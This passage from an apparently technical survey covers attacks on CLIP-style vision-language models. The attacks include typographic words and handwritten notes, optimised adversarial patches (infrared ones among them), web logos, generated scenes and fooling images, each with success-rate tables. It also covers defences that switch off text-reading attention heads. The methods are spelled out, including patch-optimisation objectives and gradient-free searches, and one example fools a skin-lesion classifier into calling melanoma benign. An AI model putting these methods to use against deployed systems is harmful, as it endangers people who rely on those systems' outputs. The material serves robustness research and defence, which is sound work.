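To measure how often the attack succeeds, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They classified the results with a linear classifier fitted to the encoder's outputs, and counted an attack as successful when the target class became the top answer. They excluded pictures that the model already assigned to the target class. Without any added text, the classifier got 74.2% of the images right.

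| Text written on the image | Target class | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These results assume an attacker who has searched for effective words. Goh and colleagues found some of the texts by inspecting neurons and others by trying short ImageNet class names until they found ones that worked, so a word picked at random would do worse.

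### Random words, and a comparison with supervised models

Wang and colleagues removed that selection in two of RoZ's test sets by picking a wrong class at random for each image. They wrote the class name at eight places on ImageNet pictures (ImageNet-T) and four on CIFAR-10 pictures (CIFAR-10-T). An attack succeeds if the model predicts the written class.

| Model | ImageNet-T, attack succeeds | ImageNet-T, correct | CIFAR-10-T, attack succeeds | CIFAR-10-T, correct |
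|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.03% | 68.7% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.4% | 22.6% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 0.02% | 75.0% | 3.7% | 65.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.1% | 45.1% | 77.5% | 17.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 0.02% | 80.1% | 2.1% | 67.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.1% | 45.6% | 89.8% | 9.5% |

For a supervised model, the letters are just an obstruction, and the meaning of the words has no effect. The supervised ResNet-50 scores only 13.9% on CIFAR-10-T because the pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so four copies of a class name cover much of the object. If its errors, which make up 86.1% of its answers, fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would choose the written class 9.6% of the time by chance. The actual figure is 8.2%. On ImageNet-T, its 31.3% of errors spread evenly over 999 wrong classes would give 0.03%, which is what Wang and colleagues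 measured.

Little of CLIP's accuracy loss on ImageNet-T comes from the added words blocking part of the image. The words lower accuracy by about 7 points for the supervised ResNet-50 and about 37 points for CLIP's ResNet-50.

The attack works much better on CIFAR-10-T than on ImageNet-T for every CLIP model. On CIFAR-10-T the written word is one of only ten everyday class names, while ImageNet-T has a thousand classes, some with names as obscure as "agaric". The letters also fill more of a CIFAR-10 picture. Wang and colleagues did not separate these effects, so the 99.4% is best read as a result for large lettering and a short list of classes.

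### Handwritten notes in photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real note in a real room has the same effect as text pasted onto an image file. Nine people used their own phones to photograph everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The 1,162 pictures cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that could matter to a self-driving car, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". For comparison, the team made two more versions of every picture, one with the writing painted over in the colour of the note and one with the same word typed onto the note.

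99 CLIP-style models were tested on images of objects with a blank note, a handwritten word or a typed word. Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Almost all the models identified the object when the note was blank. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with typed words.

That average includes 13 models with so little training that the handwriting changes their accuracy by less than two points. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points. OpenAI's models are among the worst affected. The accuracy of its 336-pixel ViT-L/14 falls from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it classifies about two thirds of the photographs by the written word instead of the object. Larger notes reduce accuracy further.

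Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwriting in research. This is mostly right for CLIP-style models. When handwriting fooled a model, the typed word also did in about 95% of cases. But typed words also succeeded in about a fifth of the cases where handwriting failed, so tests on typed text overstate how often a real note would fool a model. Typed words are a less reliable substitute for chat models, since only about 62% of the handwritten notes that misled them still did so when typed.

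Among the chat models, the LLaVA family is the most informative, because the versions tested all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9%.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, used alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
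| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest version of LLaVA is right about 85% of the time, while its encoder alone is right a third of the time. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object. It probably helps that LLaVA passes on a separate embedding for each patch of the picture, since most patches contain no writing. Pixel attacks on the same kind of encoder harmed LLaVA far more.

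Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a CLIP-style encoder that loses only 25 points to handwriting, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder. The resulting LLaVA model was not clearly more resistant, and its overall performance was lower.

### Is reading the price of recognising drawings?

OpenAI suggested that CLIP handles renditions well and is misled by written words for the same reason. The highest layers of the network respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. This helps CLIP recognize sketches, cartoons and statues, but it also means the network can respond to an object's written name as if it were the object.

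The explanation is plausible given how CLIP learns. A photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and a book cover with "Spider" on it can all have the same caption, so training pushes their embeddings together. Training a classifier on ImageNet's labels creates no comparable pressure to group them. As the explanation predicts, supervised models do worse than CLIP on drawings and don't respond to the meaning of words.

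In Wang and colleagues' results, a CLIP model that recognizes renditions better is not always easier to mislead with text, which suggests that one ability doesn't simply come with the other. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 69.3% on ImageNet-R and CLIP ResNet-50 only 60.5%, yet the ImageNet-T attack succeeds on 13.1% of images for the transformer and 40.4% for the ResNet. The relation looks closer among models of similar design. ViT-B/16 beats ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-R and is also easier to mislead, and the largest ResNet has both the highest ImageNet-R score (79.2%) and the highest attack success (50.2%). But these models are larger or finer-grained and presumably do most things better, including reading.

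The SCAM results give a more direct test because they cover models at very different stages of training. The table shows some of the models trained on DataComp, a filtered web dataset, or on CommonPool, the unfiltered collection it was drawn from. The amount of training is the number of image-text pairs the model processed, including repeats.

| Image encoder | Training set | Pairs processed | Blank note | Handwritten word |
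|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool | 13 million | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 128 million | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 13 billion | 98.9% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 13 billion | 99.5% | 60.4% |

The ViT-B/32 that processed 128 million pairs identifies the object in about 90% of the photographs and shows no sign of reading. With a hundred times as much training, the same architecture's accuracy rises nine points on photographs with blank notes and falls eleven on those with handwritten notes. Object recognition therefore appears at a smaller training scale than reading, and a CLIP-style model can learn to match pictures with captions fairly well without becoming vulnerable to written words. The test doesn't include drawings, so it can't establish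 whether robustness to renditions also appears before reading.

The choice of training images also matters. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models that had each processed about a billion pairs from differently filtered versions of CommonPool. All of the models score above 97% on blank notes.

| How the training pairs were selected | Accuracy with a handwritten word |
|---|---|
| Caption text overlaps with ImageNet's classes | 91.8% |
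| Image resembles ImageNet's classes | 91.0% |
| No filter | 88.7% |
| LAION's filter | 79.2% |
| High similarity according to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.2% |

A model trained on pairs selected with OpenAI's CLIP scores 17.5 points lower than one trained on unselected pairs. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passes on CLIP's own weakness. CLIP can read text in images, so it probably gives high scores to pictures that display the words of their own captions. The filter would then keep many such pictures, giving the new model more opportunity to learn that written words predict captions.

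OpenAI's explanation therefore holds only in a weak form. Learning from captions rewards a model for both recognising drawings and reading, but the two abilities develop at different rates and depend on different images. Details of the encoder also affect how strongly text influences the answer. Vision transformers that cut the picture into smaller patches tend to be more susceptible, perhaps because they resolve the letters better. SigLIP models, which replace CLIP's contrastive loss with one that judges each image-text pair separately, averaged 75.8% on handwritten notes, compared with 69.0% for similar CLIP models trained on the same data.

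### How the text reaches the answer

Later work on vision transformers found a route by which information about written words moves through the network. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the picture, plus one summary token that belongs to no patch. The final state of the summary token becomes the image embedding. Components called attention heads copy information between tokens, and each head's weights determine how much it copies from each token. Information about a word on a sticky note is at first only in the tokens for the patches the word covers, and it must reach the summary token to change the label.

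Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tracked where in CLIP's image encoder the object and the written word become identifiable. They wrote wrong class names on pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and fitted two simple classifiers to the summary token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rises gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stays low through the early layers, jumps in the second half and exceeds 99% at the end, in every model size they tested.

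To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. If A_t(x) is the weight that the summary token gives to patch t of image x, a head's score is

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

If a head gives the patches a total weight of 0.6, with 0.45 of it on the text, that image adds 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 to the head's score. A head that spread its attention evenly would get only 0.14, because the text covers two of the grid's 14 rows. Most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and the word became easy to predict only after the layers that contain these heads.

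A high score shows where a head attends but doesn't measure what it contributes. To get causal evidence, Hufe and colleagues fixed the summary token's attention weight on itself in these heads at a chosen value α and scaled its weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. Raising α reduced the information flowing from the patches and the written word's influence on the answer, while lowering α made the attack more effective.

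One of these heads also behaves like a text detector, directing more attention to the patches when a picture contains writing. The unaltered ImageNet pictures with unusually high attention to the patches contained watermarks and copyright notices.

### Switching the reading off

The first defences against typographic attacks required training, but did not require finding where in the model written words are processed. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, learned a matrix that projects CLIP's embeddings to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. This can work only if the two occupy at least partly different directions in the embedding space. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix (2023) leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token to place in the text prompts, so that the prompt for "dog" matches pictures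 of dogs better than pictures of the word.

Dyslexify requires no training. It ranks the heads by their text scores and switches them off one at a time by setting their contribution to the summary token to zero. It keeps a head switched off if that improves accuracy on images with misleading words, and stops once accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point. It switches off at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Hufe and colleagues compared the result with Defense-Prefix on a ViT-L model from OpenCLIP.

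| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs with handwritten words) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' set (180 photographs) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 photographs) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, no added text | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, no added text | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, no added text | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

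Neither method is better on everything. Dyslexify's most trustworthy lead is its nine points on RTA-100, because that set has a thousand photographs. Its lead on PAINT is only five pictures. Defense-Prefix's large lead on the third set is 40 of 180 pictures, which is too many to be chance, but that set has only 20 kinds of object and eight attack words.

On ImageNet-100 images with misleading words added, Dyslexify raises the same model's accuracy from 51.9% to 72.2%. The model scored 79.8% without the text, so the defence recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Dyslexify chooses the heads using this kind of data, but it also recovers about three quarters of the loss on Food-101, which was not used to choose them. The text still lowers accuracy in both cases, either through heads that stayed on or because the letters cover part of the object.

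Switching off the heads for words only slightly harms recognition of ordinary pictures, which is further evidence against the strong form of OpenAI's explanation. If the same machinery handled drawings, photographs and words throughout, switching off those heads should damage recognition generally. Instead, information about words and objects seems to travel separately through the model and combine late, which is compatible with a final-layer neuron that responds to both a spider and its name. Hufe and colleagues' ordinary test sets contain photographs of food, aircraft and ImageNet objects. Testing a model modified in this way on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch would settle whether the heads matter for renditions.

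The method also helped a CLIP-based model that classifies skin lesions. Written text reduced the model's accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and could cause the model to classify a malignant lesion as benign. Switching off the heads restored up to 19.3% and also improved accuracy on unattacked images in three of four datasets.

Dyslexify protects only the summary token, while LLaVA and similar systems also use the patch tokens, where the text remains. Hufe and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, on the grounds that writing a word is not a step along a gradient. That reason is weak because an attacker can try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, as Goh and colleagues did with class names. An attacker who can edit pixels could also try to raise the remaining heads' attention to the text. The reported gains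 therefore apply to attackers who write a word without looking for a way around the defence.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find CLIP's typographic heads without labelled images. They break each head's output into many simple features and collect the pictures that activate each one. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for text may share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The average cosine similarity among a feature's pictures therefore helps to tell the two kinds of feature apart. A second score measures how much each feature depends on the patches where they added text to unlabelled pictures.

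Their simpler intervention moves attention from the patches to the summary token in the selected heads, on every image. They report that accuracy under attack improves by 46.9% in the best case, with a loss of at most about 1% on ordinary images, across five CLIP models and four typographic benchmarks.

An adaptive version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong:

$$g_i(x)=\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta\right]$$

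Here φ_i(x) is the size of head i's contribution to the summary token, μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold. If a head's mean is 2, its standard deviation 0.5 and the threshold 3, the defence suppresses the head whenever φ_i(x) exceeds 3.5. The network runs almost unchanged on pictures without writing, and Liu and colleagues report a near-zero loss of accuracy. The defence responds to strong text signals in general, so a harmless shop sign could presumably trigger it too.

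All the defences that suppress reading make the model less useful for some tasks. A shop sign or product label often identifies what a picture shows, and a document search system needs to read text. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models for uses where manipulation is a greater danger than losing text recognition.

### Is this an adversarial example?

The day after OpenAI published its finding, Stanislav Fort, who had made the first pixel attack on CLIP, tested whether the notes work the same way as pixel perturbations. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand and pasted them onto the test images as stickers. Wrong names usually changed CLIP's answer to the written name. Correct names raised its accuracy on the 10,000 images from 87.37% to 100%.

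Fort found that small pixel changes flipped an image to another class as easily with a written word correctly naming the object as without one. He could make the model classify a cat as a "truck" by adding a sticker, then as a "dog" by perturbing the pixels, and could keep alternating the two, with the answer following the most recent change.

The attack's success depended on where Fort changed the picture. When he altered only pixels outside the sticker, the attack still reached 96% confidence in its target, compared with 98% when he could alter the whole picture. It often failed when he confined the same budget to the sticker. This might mean that CLIP's reading is relatively stable, but as Fort notes, the sticker also has fewer pixels to change. He presents mostly individual examples and gives no success rates for the attacks with and without stickers, so the description "as easily as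 before" is based on his observations rather than measured rates.

Fort concluded, with good reason, that the sticker should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. A person can see the word and understand why it affected the answer. Making the sticker requires no optimisation, and responding to the word improves accuracy when the word is correct. Words also carry real information about images on the web, where a label usually names the thing it is attached to. Goh and colleagues point out that conflicting text affects people too. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the letters spell a different colour, while CLIP makes very many mistakes on the same stimuli.

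The attack can be called adversarial because somebody alters the scene to cause an error, while the object stays the same and any person would still call it an apple. Goh and colleagues describe it as weaker than physical attacks such as adversarial patches, whose pixels an attacker optimises, because it works only on models that respond to text. They also describe it as stronger, because anyone can carry it out without a computer or access to the model.

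The formal definition of robust accuracy can accommodate this view. It only requires a different set of permitted changes. Let W be a list of words and let x ⊕ w be the image x with the word w written on it. Then

$$A_{\text{text}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\{f(x\oplus w)=y\}\Big]$$

is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whichever word the attacker writes. Neither RoZ nor SCAM measures this. Both put one given word on each picture, so their results are averages over words, and a true worst case would be lower. With pixels, average and worst case are far apart, but with words the average is already bad.

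Handwritten notes look more like a distribution shift than an attack. SCAM's photographs with handwriting are unmodified, so they count as a natural shift by Taori and colleagues' definition, even though somebody arranged the scenes, as with ObjectNet. OpenAI's CLIP performs very badly on this shift, while the supervised models in RoZ were largely unaffected by the content of the words. CLIP's robustness to natural shift therefore doesn't extend to every kind of unmodified photograph.

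If a picture shows an apple with a label that says "iPod", CLIP makes an error when it chooses "a photo of an iPod" over "a photo of an apple", because only the apple prompt is true, even though neither describes the whole scene. One could argue that the fault lies with the list of answers if CLIP would prefer a fuller description, such as "an apple with a label that says iPod". This argument has some merit, since Hufe and colleagues could predict both the object and the written word from the summary token. But adding prompts that mention the label is an impractical defence, because the user would have to anticipate the word.

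Experiments with other prompts give mixed results. Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts optimised for ordinary accuracy, but these raised attack success on ImageNet-T from 40.4% to 44.9% for CLIP's ResNet-50. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui trained to resist these attacks, improved accuracy by 8 to 32 points in Hufe and colleagues' comparison without altering the image embedding. Many of the failures can therefore be corrected by changing only the text prompt, which supports the view that the image embedding still represents the object.

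Cheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that more informative prompts reduce susceptibility to typographic attacks. But when Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, chat models remained about as susceptible as before. Westerhoff's team tested only this warning, which doesn't tell the model to expect a note or to describe the object separately from the writing.

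## Adversarial patches and other visible attacks without words

A sticker with no words on it can mislead an image classifier if an attacker has optimised its pattern. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed such a sticker and put it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a supervised ImageNet network, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for these attacks, credits Brown's team with the first universal patch, a single pattern that works across many images.

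### A limit on area instead of size

An adversarial patch covers a small part of the image, and inside that part the attacker may set the pixels to any values. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, a patch p turns the image x into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixel values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 5%. The other 95% stay as they were. An imperceptible perturbation may change every pixel, but only by a few steps out of 255.

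The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues allows a rough comparison between limiting a patch's area and limiting the change to each pixel value. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who sets each value in the patch to 0 or 1, whichever raises the score, changes it by one half on average. Over 5% of the image, this moves the score as far as changing every value in the image by 0.025, or about 6/255. CLIP's accuracy is already near zero at 2/255, so a patch of this size made for one particular image should be more than enough to fool it. A universal patch is harder to make effective because it can't be tailored to each image.

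To make one, Brown and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of a target class ŷ:

$$\hat{p}=\underset{p}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Each step samples images, locations and transformations at random, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels and updates them. A pattern that works only in one corner of one image scores badly on this average.

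Like a written word, an adversarial patch covers a small area, but a person can read the word and guess its effect, while the patch's pattern comes from optimisation and needn't mean anything to people. The optimised toaster patch also worked much better than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in at the same sizes, so it is more than a picture of its target. Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits ImageNet's labelling. A picture may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so they suggest that the network learns to find the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient to it than any real object. This explanation applies less obviously to CLIP, whose training captions can mention several things at once.

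Patches needed to be larger to fool an unfamiliar model. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a commercial recognition app, it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

### Patches against CLIP's encoders

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made universal patches for five of OpenAI's encoders. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know what others will build on it. A generator network is trained to produce one patch that pushes each patched image's embedding away from those of the original image and its caption. The training also changes which images lie near each other in the embedding space, so that a classifier fitted to the embeddings later will still fail. The patch sits in the bottom-right corner and has a budget of 0.03, apparently the share of the image it covers, which would be a square of about 39 by 39 pixels.

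The table shows by how many percentage points the patch lowered the accuracy of classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on top of each encoder. NUS-WIDE and XmediaNet are the image collections they used to make the patch.

| Encoder | ImageNet, NUS-WIDE patch | ImageNet, XmediaNet patch | STL-10, NUS-WIDE patch | STL-10, XmediaNet patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
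| ResNet-101 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 11.6 | 36.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 77.5 | 88.6 | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.8 | 67.4 | 95.6 | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 74.5 | 84.7 | 48.5 | 49.1 |

The damage is large but varies by patch. On STL-10, one patch lowers the ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy by 96 points and the other by 21. The ImageNet figures are approximate. Combined with the error rates Zhou and colleagues report, they imply clean accuracies between 81% and 94%, but a linear classifier on OpenAI's best encoder reached only 85.4% on the full test set, so the test probably used an easier selection of ImageNet.

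Older universal attacks did much less harm to image-text retrieval with the same encoders. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the 400 million pairs in CLIP's training set. Their own results count against that explanation, because the new patch defeated the same encoders with the same training. A better explanation seems to be that the older attacks were mostly designed for ordinary classifiers.

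These patches carry over to new datasets and tasks, but always on the encoder they were made for. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call AdvCLIP's effects unstable and use a method closer to DeepFool. For each image, they find the nearest wrong captions and push the image's embedding past the boundary with each one, adding all the changes to one shared patch. They attack CLIP's published weights without fitting a classifier first.

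Physical tests have gone furthest in infrared. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed a cold patch that is worn under an outer garment, hidden from view but visible to a thermal camera. The patch is a square grid of curved lines, a quarter as high as the person. They searched for the design using the encoder's embeddings but not its gradients, and simulated folds in the cloth, changes of viewpoint and camera noise during the search. They fine-tuned four CLIP-style encoders on infrared images, then tested each on 300 pictures of people with 80 possible labels. Any answer other than "person" counted as a successful attack.

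| Encoder | New patch | Best of three older infrared patterns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.3% | 22.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.3% | 20.7% |

OpenAI's CLIP and Meta-CLIP use the same type of encoder here, so the encoder's design alone doesn't explain the 60-point difference. The figures come from patches pasted into image files. Hu and colleagues also filmed someone wearing the patch from about 6 to 13 metres away and report that it worked in real scenes.

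Attackers sometimes use several patches against chat models. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) sets a maximum of four, because more would cover most of the image.

The evidence for these attacks is thinner than for pixel perturbations. AdvCLIP's classification results depend on a trained final layer, and the infrared results depend on fine-tuned encoders. Neither study compares CLIP with a supervised model at the same patch size, so we can't tell from them which is more fragile. The direct counterpart of the banana experiment would be a printed patch, photographed in ordinary light and classified by unmodified zero-shot CLIP.

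More web data would probably not remove the weakness, because the attacker optimises the patch against the trained encoder and the pattern need not resemble anything online. If one sticker became common on the web, a later model might learn to ignore it, but the attacker could then compute another for that model.

### Logos and graphics from the web

Some graphics that people made for ordinary purposes also change CLIP's answers. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched a public collection of captioned web images for such graphics, using CLIP with prompts such as "a photo of a graphic". They found 87,000 candidates and sorted them into text, graphics with text and graphics without text. They removed any text that matched a class name, since that would be an ordinary typographic attack.

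They then pasted the candidates at random places onto pictures from other classes, ten per class, and ranked them by how often the model gave the label they wanted. For the highest-ranked candidates, they also searched for the best position, usually the top centre. An attacker can do this without access to the model's gradients, using only its answers.

The graphics measured a tenth of the image size. To make sure they didn't succeed only by covering something important, Qraitem and colleagues counted only images that the model still classified correctly with a blank mask in the same place. Single graphics reached success rates of up to 90%, and combinations came close to 100% in some cases. Text worked best, including misspellings such as "senors" for "senior", and graphics without text were the weakest type. Some of their associations are easy to understand, such as the one between red-and-white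 designs and "Japan", but others are less obvious, such as the one between a Wi-Fi symbol and "Airbus".

The highest rates came from tasks about people, such as telling smiling from frowning faces. Qraitem and colleagues suggest this is because text often accompanies people on the web. Flipping a choice between two labels also requires only a small shift in the embedding, so these rates would probably be lower with a thousand classes.

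These attacks transfer better between encoders than the targeted pixel perturbations in *Adversarial Illusions*, which almost never worked across architectures. Graphics that Qraitem and colleagues found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another, and lost the most on SigLIP. This is probably because the encoders learned the same associations from similar web images, whereas a pixel perturbation depends on details of one network's gradients.

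More web data of the same kind would probably preserve this weakness, because the associations come from the web. Data in which a logo appeared beside many unrelated subjects, with captions that mentioned it only as a logo, might help, because the logo would no longer predict any one subject. Existing filters don't achieve this, since models trained on DataComp were only slightly more resistant than those trained on LAION's data. Describing the graphic in the prompt reduced attack success rates by up to 15%, and helped least with graphics that contain no text.

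### Images composed from concepts that share a neuron

Ordinary objects in an image can also mislead CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked for unrelated concepts that CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder represents with the same neuron. They traced each neuron's contribution through the later attention heads to the final embedding, found that it lies roughly along a single direction, and approximated that direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. The sum for one neuron includes both "yacht" and "cabriolet", so when a picture of a boat activates that neuron, the picture's embedding also moves towards cars.

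To make CLIP mistake one class for another, they take the difference v between the text embeddings of the two classes and select the 100 neurons whose directions line up with it most closely. Each word j then gets the score

$$w_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_j^{\,n}\,\langle v,r_n\rangle$$

where γ is the word's weight in neuron n's list. A high score means that the word contributes to neurons that matter for this choice. A language model writes scene descriptions that combine high-scoring words with the true object, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The team removed by hand any picture that lacked the true object or contained the wrong one.

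| True class → CLIP's answer | Successes per 100 images | Same method, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The success rates are low, and CLIP had only two labels to choose from in each test. But an attacker can discard the failures and needs only about 4 to 19 attempts to get one usable image. The comparison with random neurons also shows that strange scenes alone rarely cause these errors.

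This attack is the closest in this section to natural distribution shift, because the generator makes whole scenes without optimising pixels. More varied training images might well correct errors on particular combinations, and Gandelsman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the generated pictures. It is less clear whether that would remove the general problem, because a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one concept, and broader data also adds concepts.

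### One image that fits many captions

A single image can match a long list of captions better than real photographs do. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, produced such images by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\min_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(c_k)\big)$$

over a set of captions c_k. The minimum makes each step improve whichever caption currently fits worst, so the image can't succeed by matching a few captions very well. For the titles of ten famous paintings, the paintings themselves had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. An unrecognisable image optimised from random pixels had at least 0.54 with all ten.

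The fooling image does little harm in classification, where the model compares different captions for one image. But an image search ranks many images against a caption, and the fooling image comes first for every targeted query.

Freiberger and colleagues link the attack to the modality gap between image and text embeddings. Simple geometry shows how this could work. If K captions have embeddings of length one and every pair has cosine c, the direction midway between them has a cosine with each of

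$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

With c = 0.5, this is 0.74 for 10 captions and 0.71 for 100. Real photographs stay near 0.3 because their embeddings lie in the image region. An optimiser that is not limited to realistic pictures can move the embedding closer to the text region, where it matches many captions at once better than photographs do.

As a test, they moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the difference between the two averages. The table shows the share of real ImageNet photographs that a fooling image outscored, across 25 targeted classes.

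| How they made the image | Original CLIP | Same image, gap narrowed | New image, gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised from random pixels | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Changed an existing picture by up to 15/255 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Searched using only CLIP's scores | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The last column matters most, because an attacker would adapt to the change. Narrowing the gap helps considerably, but a new image still beats between 39% and 63% of the photographs. This supports the link but doesn't prove it. An equal shift in some other direction would be a useful control. The attack without access to the weights took a lot of computation, scoring about 28 candidates in each of 50,000 rounds, or 1.4 million images in total.

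Training on more captioned images probably would not remove these fooling images as long as it leaves the gap between image and text embeddings in place, as CLIP's training does. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two later models with modified training methods. Changing how training arranges the two sets of embeddings therefore looks more promising than adding image-text pairs.

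## Why diverse web data does not protect against the worst case

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million varied pictures, and changes of one or two steps per pixel value still make it misclassify almost everything. A short argument explains how both can be true:

1. Training minimises the average loss over image-caption pairs as they occur on the web.
2. Test sets of natural shift also consist of natural images, which people chose without using the model's gradients.
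3. Adversarial perturbations lie in directions that natural variation almost never follows.
4. The loss therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to ignore those directions, however varied the images are.

If the argument is right, more varied web data should raise accuracy under natural shift and leave robust accuracy near zero.

### What the training loss and the test sets have in common

The contrastive loss is an average over batches of real pairs, so it rewards a model for handling whatever those pairs contain. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten kinds of variation within ImageNet's pictures. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on six of these, including unusual shapes, textures and colours, but worse on unusual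 poses and partly visible objects.

Models trained on LAION's web images handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's data, which handled backgrounds and poses better. LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs all showed the same trend, so adding more LAION data did not change which variations a model handled unusually well.

The second premise has two partial exceptions, ImageNet-A and the video sets. ImageNet-A was filtered only once, against one fixed network, and Taori and colleagues use an example from language to show how quickly newer models can overcome such a filter. The best model scored 59% on Swag, a language test filtered in this way, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. The video sets score a classifier on its worst frame, but only among a few frames that a camera happened to record.

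### How far a random change moves the score

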